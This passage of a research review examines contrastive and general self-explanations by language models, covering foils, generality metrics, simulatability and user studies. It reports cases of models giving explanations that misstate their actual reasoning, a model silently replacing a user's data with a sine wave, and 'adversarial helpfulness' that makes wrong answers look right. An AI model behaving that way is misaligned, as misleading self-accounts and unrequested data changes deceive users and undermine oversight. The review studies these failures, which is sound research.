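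On English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but it was much lower on some longer and harder texts. In news articles about forced labour, the models had to find evidence of specific abuses. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48, depending on the model, for excessive overtime, which has telltale words such as "hours". It ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of workers' vulnerability, which has no such vocabulary. On evidence for and against claims about climate change, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. The human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.36 on that task, so no model could have been expected to score much higher.

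Brandl and Eberle also masked the selected words a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative fell. The words the models quoted were at least as influential as the words people had highlighted, particularly in the first tenth of the text masked. But the researchers chose the masking order by testing which words caused the largest drop, and the effect was weaker when they masked the quoted words in random order. So the quotations contained influential words, but a user who sees only an unranked list wouldn't know which ones.

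For the reviews and news articles, the researchers asked the model for quotations only when it had answered correctly, but people often ask for an explanation because they suspect a mistake.

### Evidence for and against the label

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, included the model's mistakes. He had DeepSeek-R1 label and explain more than 100,000 film reviews, news articles, and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Instead of human highlights, he used a simple classifier, trained on the same task, that weights each word for or against a label. For each text, he took up to five of the strongest words on each side and calculated the share that appeared in DeepSeek's explanation.

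| Texts | Supporting words, correct answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Contradicting words, correct answers | Contradicting words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| News articles | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Short descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |

When DeepSeek was wrong, its explanations mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Patil suggests that explanations of wrong answers tend to cite misleading cues. However, the paper is unclear about which label the words contradict. Its introduction refers to the label DeepSeek predicted, but its description of the experiment refers to the label the simple classifier predicted.

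The difference matters most when DeepSeek is wrong and the classifier is right. Suppose DeepSeek calls our film review "positive" and cites "superb" and "lovely", while the classifier correctly calls it "negative". "Superb" is then a contradicting word relative to the classifier's label, although it supports DeepSeek's answer. The pattern in the table might therefore show only that DeepSeek cites evidence for its own answers.

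Another of Patil's experiments fits this reading. He removed words from the news articles and had DeepSeek label the articles again. Its accuracy was 85.4% without random words, 84.8% without the supporting words and 87.7% without the contradicting ones. Compared with removing random words, removing the contradicting words corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. If those words had counted against DeepSeek's own label, removing them should have strengthened its mistakes.

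Patil cautions that his method compares explanations with an outside classifier and does not measure faithfulness. The method also relies on matching words, so an explanation that mentions "a weak plot" gets no credit for the phrase "the story drags". A good verbal contrast may also need to cite evidence for both sides. For example, "The complaints outweigh the praise" mentions the praise to explain why it didn't decide the label. A measure of contrast therefore has to account for which side the explanation says each piece of evidence supports.

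### Does naming a foil change the evidence?

Annotators usually highlight the reasons for a label without having a foil in mind. This matters only if people would mark different words with a foil. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In one condition, annotators marked the words that explained why a biography described, for example, a nurse. In the other, they marked the words that explained why it described a nurse rather than a physician.

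Annotators marked eight words on average when given no foil and four when given one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" when there was no foil, but not when the foil was "physician". Lipton's account would predict this, because physicians have medical degrees too.

Even so, selections made with a foil agreed with those made without one about as well as selections within each condition agreed with each other. Kappa between the two conditions ranged from 0.40 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, but that they choose words more selectively when they have a foil.

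This level of agreement is compatible with the foil having a large effect. For example, an annotator might mark eight words of a 60-word biography without a foil, then keep only four of them with a foil because the other four apply equally to it. The foil has removed half of the explanation, yet kappa between the two selections is 0.63, well within the range that the researchers found. The halving in length may be the more informative result, but the contrastive condition also had a screening round with clear guidelines, which could have made its annotators more selective.

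The researchers then made the same comparison for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, older language models that they had trained to classify the texts. The explanations were importance scores computed from the models' internals, not self-explanations. One set of scores explained the model's output for the fact alone, and the other explained the output for the fact minus the output for the foil. On the biographies, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.88 to 0.93 for the RoBERTa models, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. On film reviews with two labels, it was above 0.99 for the RoBERTa model they tested, presumably because evidence for one label is also evidence against the other.

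The two sets differed more when the model was less sure of its answer, which is also when a user has most reason to ask about the runner-up. Eberle and colleagues add that the occupations they used are quite distinct. Naming the foil might matter much more with hundreds of labels that are close in meaning.

### Changing the foil

To check whether a self-explanation responds to the foil, a user can keep the fact the same, change the foil and ask again. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an example of why the answer should change. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. "Because he hates tea" explains only the choice of water over tea.

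With the film review, the check could work like this:

1. Have the model label the review, and make several copies of the conversation.
2. In one copy, ask, "Why negative rather than positive?" In another, ask, "Why negative rather than mixed?"
3. In further copies, ask each question again in slightly different words, to see how much the explanation varies when the foil stays the same.
4. Remove the names of the labels from the explanations and ask someone who hasn't seen the questions to match each explanation to its foil.

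If the model cites the dragging story and the senseless ending both times, the reader won't be able to match the explanations. In that case, the model has explained why the review is unfavourable, but not why it is negative rather than mixed. The third step is needed because a model rarely writes the same explanation twice, so different wording alone doesn't show that the foil made a difference.

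Someone's training in head and neck surgery may explain equally well why a model calls them a surgeon rather than a psychologist and why it calls them a surgeon rather than a physician, so repeating that reason for both foils would be correct. The check works better with foils that share different things with the fact. For a review labeled "negative", the foils "positive" and "mixed" differ in this way, because only a mixed review would share the complaints.

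A model can also pass the test using only general knowledge of reviews, so the reason it gives must still be tested separately, for example by removing the evidence it cites and asking for the label again.

The foil-change check follows from the research above, but none of the studies described here ran it on self-explanations, so they don't show how often models give the same reason regardless of which foil the user names.

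### The foil the asker had in mind

An explanation can pass this check and still answer the wrong question. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people reading an explanation often supply their own foil, which may differ from the one the explanation addresses. According to Miller, people are good at inferring an unstated foil from cues such as language and tone, but a typed "why?" gives a chatbot little of either.

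Besch and Gerstenberg found that participants tended to choose as the foil whatever others thought could have happened instead. They also tested two rival accounts of how people infer the foil. They divided 200 people in the United States into four groups of about 50. One group chose the foil, and another chose what could have happened instead. A third chose what could happen next, before learning the outcome. The fourth learned the outcome and chose the alternative closest to it.

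People's choices of foil correlated at 0.82 with what others said could have happened instead, compared with 0.58 for what others expected beforehand and 0.62 for what others called closest. So people seem to infer the foil by considering what might surprise the questioner once the outcome is known. In one scene, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Before the outcome, a reader may expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader would naturally ask why she did that rather than turn on the air conditioning.

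The four language models in the study answered each question 50 times, giving only a letter. The two larger models usually agreed with the most common human choice, but all four were poor at reflecting how divided people were. The researchers measured this with cross-entropy, which is lower when a model's spread of answers is closer to the human one. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave a cross-entropy of 0.86. The models ranged from 1.65 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2.63 for the smaller Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 1.75. Answers spread evenly over the three options would have scored ln 3, or about 1.10, which is better than any of the models.

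This is probably because the models gave nearly the same answer every time, even to questions that people read in different ways. A chatbot that does this will often choose the most popular foil, but may not recognise when a question is ambiguous and it should ask the user what they meant.

The questioners in these scenes were fictional, so there was no true foil, only a majority opinion about what someone probably meant. The scenes were also about people's actions rather than a model's answers. Researchers could test this more directly by having users write down the answer they expected from a chatbot before asking why it gave the answer it did, and then comparing the expected answer with the foil the chatbot addressed.

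When the user hasn't named the foil, the chatbot can name it. If it replied, "Negative rather than positive, because the ending makes no sense", a user who had expected "mixed" would see at once that it had answered a different question.

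## What does it mean for an explanation to be general, and how is that measured?

An explanation can answer the right question about one review without helping the user predict how the model would label the next one. Generality should distinguish explanations that do help from those that don't, but the term can refer to either an explanation's wording, as when "poor acting" replaces "the lead mumbles every line", or its scope, the range of other inputs it covers.

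An explanation can have general wording without general scope, or the reverse. Here are two explanations of the "negative" label for the film review about the superb cast and the dragging story:

- "Negative, because some aspects of the film let it down." This wording would fit almost any unfavourable review. But a reader who doesn't know which aspects count can't use it to predict the label of a new one.
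- "Negative, because the review contains the word *but*." This wording is very specific, since it quotes a single word of the input. Yet it predicts a label for every review that contains "but". The prediction may well be wrong, but anyone can check it.

### Scoring the words

A lexical measure scores words one at a time. One option is to use WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. "Lead", in the sense of an actor with a main part, is at the end of this chain:

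entity → physical entity → causal agent → person → entertainer → performer → actor → lead

A word's depth is the number of steps down from "entity". For example, "lead" has a depth of 7, "performer" 5 and "person" 3. An explanation that uses "performer" where the review uses "lead" is two levels more general. To compare whole texts, one can average the depths of their nouns.

Depth in WordNet's hierarchy is an unreliable measure of how general a word is. "Lead" is also a metal, a clue and a strap for a dog, and each sense has its own place in the hierarchy, so a program must first work out which one the reviewer meant. Adjectives aren't in the hierarchy, so the measure skips "superb", "lovely" and the "poor" in "poor acting", although these words express much of a reviewer's opinion. Depth also depends on how finely WordNet's editors divided a subject. By the shortest route from the top of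 the hierarchy, "dog" has a depth of 8, one more than "lead", but this hardly shows that "dog" is the more specific word.

Another option is to count how often each word occurs in a large collection of text, because general words tend to be common. Technical terms are often exceptions. "Neoplasm" is more general than "cancer" because it covers benign as well as malignant tumours, but it is much rarer, so a frequency count would wrongly rank "cancer" as the more general word.

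Neither measure handles negation. After "no", a broader noun makes a claim stronger rather than vaguer. "Performer" is more general than "actor", but "No performer is audible" rules out more than "No actor is audible" because it also excludes audible singers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses WordNet to vary test questions rather than to score explanations. The method replaces a key term with a synonym or a more general word, although the paper's example replaces "a car" with the more specific "a sports car".

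### Comparing the meanings

Semantic measures compare whole sentences. One of them uses entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the input entails the explanation but the explanation doesn't entail the input, the explanation is more general. For example, "The lead mumbles every line" entails "An actor speaks unclearly", but the reverse fails because the actor might have a minor part, so the second sentence is more general. This test also handles negation correctly, since "No performer is audible" entails "No actor is audible" but not the reverse.

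In practice, a classifier has to judge the entailment, and it can get word senses wrong or miss that every cancer is a neoplasm. Strict entailment is also rarer than it seems. "The lead mumbles every line" doesn't entail "The acting is poor", because the part might call for mumbling. The film review doesn't entail "The complaints outweigh the praise" either, because the reviewer never compares the two. The test would then find no entailment in either direction, although the explanation is clearly worded more generally than the review.

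The other common semantic measure is embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A large distance between a review and its explanation shows that they differ in meaning, but distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which text is more general. An explanation about the wrong film would also be far from the review. As with the swapped peanuts and raisins, "The ending makes sense" and "The ending makes no sense" may get similar embeddings.

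Since Kargul's abstract doesn't define its measures, it is unclear which of these problems affect CoSEM's results on generality.

### Predicting other answers

General scope needs a different kind of test because it depends on how the model behaves. The standard method comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered "no".

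The method has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the explanation and write new questions that it seems to settle.
3. A reader judges whether the explanation implies an answer to each new question, and the researchers discard those for which it doesn't.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

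Two scores follow from this:

precision = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*h*(*x*′ᵢ) = *f*(*x*′ᵢ)]

generality = 1 − the average of α(*x*′ᵢ, *x*′ⱼ) over all pairs of different questions

Here *n* is the number of questions that remain after the third step, *x*′ᵢ is one of them, *h* gives the reader's prediction, *f* gives the model's answer, and α measures how similar two questions are. Precision is therefore the share of predictions that match the model's answers, and generality is the variety of the questions for which the reader could make a prediction.

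Chen and colleagues illustrate generality with the explanation "Humans do not consume meat", which implies answers to "Do Christians consume meat?", "Do Americans consume meat?" and "Do kids consume meat?" One of their three versions of α divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "do". Each pair here shares two words ("consume" and "meat") out of four, so every similarity is 0.5 and generality is 0.5. "Muslims do not consume meat" would apply to a narrower set of questions.

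The score also depends on how the questions are worded. If "Are Americans meat eaters?" replaces the second question, two of the three similarities fall to 0.2, the average falls to 0.3 and generality rises to 0.7, even though the explanation covers the same people. The choice of similarity measure, α, matters at least as much. On one set of questions, average generality was 0.66 when α used shared words and 0.30 when it used embeddings. So a generality score means little by itself, and explanations are comparable only if the same method produced their questions and scores.

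### The results from 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Whether the model explained before or after answering made little difference. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people had preferred, precision ranged from 85% to 93%. But GPT-4 replaced the human readers on that task, so the highest scores come from GPT-4 predicting its own answers.

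To check the method, the researchers made each model defend the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score distinguishes explanations that match a model's behaviour from those that don't.

Generality and precision were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.05), so explanations that covered a wider range of questions were about as reliable as narrower ones. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation (a correlation of about 0.01), which suggests that training models to please their readers won't make their explanations more predictive.

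These models are now old. Readers also disagreed about what an explanation implies. For example, one model said a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, and explained this by giving their average lifespans. Some readers thought this explanation also settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because comparing lifespans would answer that too. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't give a lifespan for turtles or sharks.

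### What later work has changed

A precision of 80% is much less impressive if readers would have reached 75% without the explanation. Madsen and colleagues point out that people may predict a model's answers from their knowledge of the world rather than from what it wrote. The 11% to 37% reduction in errors that Mayne and colleagues found allows for this, because it compares predictions made with and without the explanation. They calculate

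gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it. In the example above, the gain is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, so the explanation removes a fifth of the errors. For the 18 models they tested, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also object to questions that a language model invents, because these can differ too much from the original. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model gave the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier. The new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues instead take new cases from real datasets that differ from the original in at most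 two features. This makes the test fairer, but an explanation gets no credit for covering cases that differ more.

The source of the new questions can change the result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions and which judge model made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on prompts with a planted hint, but only 2 on more general questions.

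Karvonen and colleagues' work shows how to find an explanation's scope. While converting a user's code to MATLAB, a programming language, a model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Another model investigated by running related prompts, and found that the first model also plotted sine waves in response to other MATLAB prompts but never did so with R or JavaScript. These results support the explanation that the model has a habit specific to MATLAB. This isn't a self-explanation, but a user could check the scope of one in the same way.

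### Summaries and medical advice

No explanation could let a reader predict the exact wording of a summary or other free text, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into small units of information. An explanation covers a new input only if all its units apply to that input. "The summary should include the key event" covers almost any news article, while "the summary should mention the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics" covers very few. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's output for an input the explanation covers.

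For GPT-4 Turbo, the human evaluation gave these scores, with ranges for explanations written before and after the output.

| Task | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.49–0.52 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Medical advice | 0.20–0.26 | 0.51–0.59 |

This comparison is not a fair test of whether general explanations are more accurate, because the prompts told the model to avoid specific topics when explaining summaries but to cite the patient's details when explaining medical advice. High precision is also easy to get with "the key event", since almost any competent summary mentions it, and the study had no baseline without the explanation. The program that split up the explanations was much less accurate on medical advice (57%) than on news (96%), so the medical scores are less reliable. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the method may suit tasks that depend on skill better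 than those that depend on knowledge.

### Leaving out causes

An explanation can also seem general because it leaves something out. "Negative, because the ending makes no sense" implies that any review with this complaint will be negative. If the model's answer also depended on the complaint that the story drags, the explanation applies to fewer reviews than it seems to. Under Limpijankit and colleagues' rule, removing a unit from an explanation never reduces the number of inputs it covers, so an incomplete explanation may score as more general than a complete one.

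Omissions of this kind are probably common. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three people read GPT-4's replies to 200 varied instructions. For 137 of the replies, at least two of the three readers found an explanation. According to the paper's table, 79 of these (58%) were selective, meaning they named some of the contributing causes, and 86 (63%) contained illustrative elements such as examples. The text gives lower counts of 61 and 58, but the table's totals match its breakdown by type of instruction.

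Most of the selective explanations came from requests for facts or lists, where a complete account is seldom possible. For instance, an explanation of why eating less beef helps the climate may cite methane from cattle but leave out deforestation. In maths, where a full derivation is often short, only 4 of 19 explanations were selective. But annotators judged only whether an explanation listed contributing factors, so a "yes" doesn't prove that it left any out.

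An illustration can be more specific than the question and still help the reader generalize. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of explaining 12 ÷ 4 by sharing a pizza cut into 12 pieces among four people, which helps the reader see how to divide other numbers. Such an illustration needn't describe how the model reached the answer. Many of the explanations in their study were about the world rather than the model's own decisions, and they weren't contrastive, so the study shows how GPT-4 tends to explain things but doesn't measure how often its contrastive explanations leave out a cause.

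### When a narrower explanation is better

More general wording isn't always an improvement. "Some aspects of the film let it down" would score well on word frequency but predict nothing. Chen and colleagues' generality score wouldn't necessarily penalise it, because the score averages over pairs of questions that the explanation settles and gives no result when there are no such pairs. A researcher who leaves these cases out of the overall average would ignore the least informative explanations.

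An explanation that covers more cases is not more useful if its predictions are wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would avoid intervening. That principle covers every dilemma with equal numbers, and it predicts that the model would still continue if the men and women were swapped. When the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve. A narrower explanation that mentioned gender would have been more useful.

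A contrastive explanation is narrow by design because it concerns one foil. The explanation "negative rather than mixed, because the praise is only for the cast and the score" may reveal little about how the model separates "negative" from "positive". Measuring its generality on all kinds of reviews would penalize it for this, even though the user asked about only one distinction. A fairer test would use reviews that combine praise with complaints, where "negative" and "mixed" are both plausible, and measure whether a reader can predict from the explanation which label the model will choose.

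## Do these explanations help people?

A user may find an explanation helpful and still be no better at predicting the model or deciding when to trust it. Studies of usefulness therefore need to specify what they measure. There are at least four possibilities, listed here from the least informative to the most:

1. The reader says that the explanation helped. This is cheap to measure, but it shows only what the reader thought of the explanation.
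2. The reader can state the contrast. For example, after reading why the film review is "negative" rather than "mixed", they can say in their own words that the praise covers only the cast and the score. This shows that they understood the explanation, but people can repeat a false explanation as easily as a true one.
3. The reader gets better at predicting the model's answers to new inputs. This is simulatability, and a false explanation will usually fail the test.
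4. The reader makes better decisions, either with the model's help or later without it. This is often the reason for wanting an explanation in the first place.

The fourth measure doesn't include the third. Someone can learn a task from an explanation without learning how the model works, and someone who can predict all of a model's answers may still not know which are wrong.

CoSEM found that some explanations helped people understand the contrast, which probably falls under the first or second measure. None of the studies below tested the second measure directly.

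### Which explanations people prefer

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 adults in the United States to rank six styles of explanation. Each participant read one of six scenarios in which an AI system delivers a decision. The decisions were a refused loan, a warning of heart trouble, a medical all-clear, a predicted late arrival, and film recommendations that the user either liked or disliked. For the loan, the styles included:

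- Complete: a list of every factor for and against the applicant, such as a clean credit history, a good credit score and no job.
- Contrast with another person: the applicant has no job or income, whereas a customer who got a loan had both.
- Contrast with the past: the applicant got a loan two years ago, when she had a job.
- Counterfactual: the applicant would have got the loan if she had a job that paid more than $40,000.

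The other two styles compared her with someone who was also refused.

Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for understandability, usefulness, trust, sufficient detail and general preference, although they found it easier to pick out the important information in four of the other styles. This fits poorly with Miller's view that people want a short answer to a contrastive question. For the refused loan, however, the counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular. A contrast with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete explanation for the late arrival, and so did a contrast with another patient for the heart warning. Ahn and colleagues' result for the late arrival seems to conflict with their later statement that contrastive explanations are less effective when time is short.

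Preferences also varied between people. More educated participants found the complete explanation easier to understand. In written comments, 13 people rejected comparisons of any kind, and 14 disliked being compared with others, preferring explanations about their own past or what they could have done differently. Another 135 commented on particular factors, often preferring an explanation because it mentioned one they already believed was important, such as income. This suggests that a high rating can reflect agreement with the reader's existing beliefs, which is closer to plausibility than to understanding.

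The survey dates from 2022, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves for fictional decisions. Participants also saw all six styles together, so those who preferred a short explanation had already read the complete one. The study is good evidence that no single style suits everyone, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not reflect how well people understand a decision.

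### Predicting the model's next answer

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested whether people could predict GPT-4's answers better after reading its explanations. The prompts asked GPT-4 to reason step by step or to justify its answer but did not name a foil, so the explanations were not specifically contrastive.

The original questions came from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Hong and Roth suspected that the measured benefit of an explanation might depend on how researchers change the question, so they compared seven methods. In three of them, a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3 70B) wrote a follow-up question whose answer it thought it could guess from the original answer. The other four made more controlled changes:

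- Presupposition flip: GPT-4 added a condition intended to reverse the answer. One original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The new one asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.
- Lexical substitution: a program replaced a key term with a synonym or a more general word.
- Scalar adjustment: a word such as "all" became a weaker or stronger one, such as "some".
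- Contextualization: the new question included one or two relevant facts.

These four draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which tell speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

Twenty-eight student volunteers took part. They saw an original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy was as follows.

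| Changed questions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, a very large increase given that accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Judging from the table, with 100 questions of each type, that gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Hong and Roth report no significance test for the gain and call it modest and uneven. The explanations always came in the second phase, and no comparison group made predictions twice without them, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice.

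The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps. One volunteer read an explanation that mentioned a national programme offering free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, inferred that few pupils are guaranteed a lunch, and used that to predict the next answer. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. Some included a convincing but irrelevant detail that led people to abandon a correct prediction. In Hong and Roth's example, a volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

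### Why the judge models gained more

Hong and Roth also had two judge models make the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 15 to 16 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1.

These gains aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' two points, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and predicted answers to questions that GPT-4 had written, its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 77% to 92%, and its accuracy on those rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen by about 7 points instead of 15. Much of the gain therefore came from GPT-4.1 answering more often,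 although the explanations did make more questions predictable.

The judges also became less likely to repeat the model's first answer. In the bowling example, GPT-4 first answered "no", and a reader who knows only this may predict "no" again for the modified Oscars. GPT-4's explanation mentioned that Oscars and bowling pins differ in shape and weight. The new question removes those differences, so a reader who has seen the explanation has a reason to expect a different answer.

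With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1 repeated GPT-4's original answer 2 to 10 percentage points less often, depending on the question type. When the original answer was wrong, the drop was 20 to 30 points on questions written by language models and 1 to 15 points on the other four types. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations reduce the tendency to echo the original answer, but they tested only judge models, so it is still unknown whether human readers benefit in the same way. The effect also varied with the model being explained. When Llama 3.3 wrote its explanations after answering, GPT-4.1 became slightly more likely to repeat Llama's wrong answers on five of the seven question types.

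### Learning from a contrast

A doctor who consults an AI system may care more about choosing the right treatment than about predicting what the system will do. In a 2025 conference paper, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations improve people's own decisions. The researchers designed these explanations rather than having a language model explain its own answers.

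The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of them, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The researchers produced each contrastive explanation in four steps:

1. A scoring model based on an expert's choices selects the best exercise, which is the fact. For Natalie, this is pilates.
2. A second model, based on the choices of ordinary people, predicts the wrong answer that people are most likely to give, which is the foil. For Natalie, this is resistance training.
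3. A program compares the two exercises on each feature, such as intensity or flexibility.
4. GPT-4 turns the differences into prose and adds any common knowledge that the reader needs.

For each feature *c*, the third step calculates

Δ*c* = *w*c [*g*c(*x*, fact) − *g*c(*x*, foil)].

Here *x* is the person, *g*c measures how well an exercise suits that person on feature *c*, and *w*c is the weight that the expert's choices imply for that feature. If the two exercises suit the person equally well on a feature, the difference is zero and the explanation omits that feature. Shared causes cancel, as Lipton described, but here the program cancels them before a language model writes any text.

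Natalie's contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the fact that people often do it indoors in groups.

The researchers recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628 after removing those who seemed careless or confused. Each participant made five choices alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by participants' scores on the last five choices, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

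| Group | Accuracy on the last five choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% |

People gave an average of 0.4 more correct answers out of five with the predicted foil than with the one-sided explanation, a statistically significant but fairly small effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.35). The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant, so the evidence that anticipating the user's mistake matters is weaker than the paper's title might suggest.

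Surprisingly, using the participant's actual choice as the foil did no better, even though it removes the need to guess what they were thinking. In that group, people chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better. They felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the predicted foil before deciding. They did not learn significantly more or less than the groups given the one-sided explanation or the predicted foil.

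How much people learned was also unrelated to how competent they felt, a good reason to distrust the first measure of usefulness. Contrasts with the predicted foil were more helpful to people who like to consider opposing views than to those who don't (52% against 42% on the last five choices).

The experiment shows that a well-designed contrast can teach people a little more about a task in a single session. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit lasts or extends to experts. An explanation that teaches people about exercise also isn't necessarily faithful. Suppose a language model recommended pilates only because the name Natalie often appears near that word in its training data. It could still write the explanation about flexibility, and the reader would learn just as much about exercise without learning why the model recommended pilates.

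### Relying on wrong answers

Contrastive explanations didn't help participants notice the AI's mistakes. The researchers simulated the AI and made its advice wrong on 4 of the 14 assisted choices. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, whether they saw the one-sided explanation or the one with the predicted foil. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the contrast may not have helped because the foil in these cases was an even worse exercise than the one the AI recommended.

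A persuasive but unfaithful self-explanation, contrastive or not, can make people more confident in an answer without helping them understand it. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe research on "adversarial helpfulness", in which an explanation makes a wrong answer look right. They warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations.

Users can benefit from relying more on a model even if they get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its explanations lead a user to accept 80% of its answers instead of 60%, whether right or wrong. The user now accepts 64 right answers instead of 48, and 16 wrong ones instead of 12. Someone who would otherwise have guessed is better off, but an expert who would have corrected most of the wrong answers may be worse off.

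*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an experiment that explanations increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions but didn't meaningfully improve average accuracy or the match between confidence and accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they saw a neutral explanation or the prediction alone.

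Readers may not be able to spot unfaithful explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers may therefore benefit more from something they can check, such as a source, than from a better argument.

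But explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with its correct answers 89.2% of the time and recovered from its wrong ones 47.5% of the time. Both rates were the highest for any kind of support, though the second was still below half. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to check an argument, so a reader can notice a bad step. Readers can't check a prediction about a stranger's health or income in this way.

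### Can prediction answer the objection?

Simulatability studies give some evidence that self-explanations do more than make an answer sound convincing. The self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested removed 11% to 37% of the errors in predicting how a model would answer a different question. Explanations that were only persuasive shouldn't improve those predictions, so these must contain some information about how the model behaves.

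However, the predictions came from five language models, which may use that information better than people do. By the same formula, the explanations in Hong and Roth's study removed only about 5% of the volunteers' errors. The two studies used different questions and models, so the gap doesn't show that people use explanations less well, but Mayne and colleagues' result may not hold for human readers.

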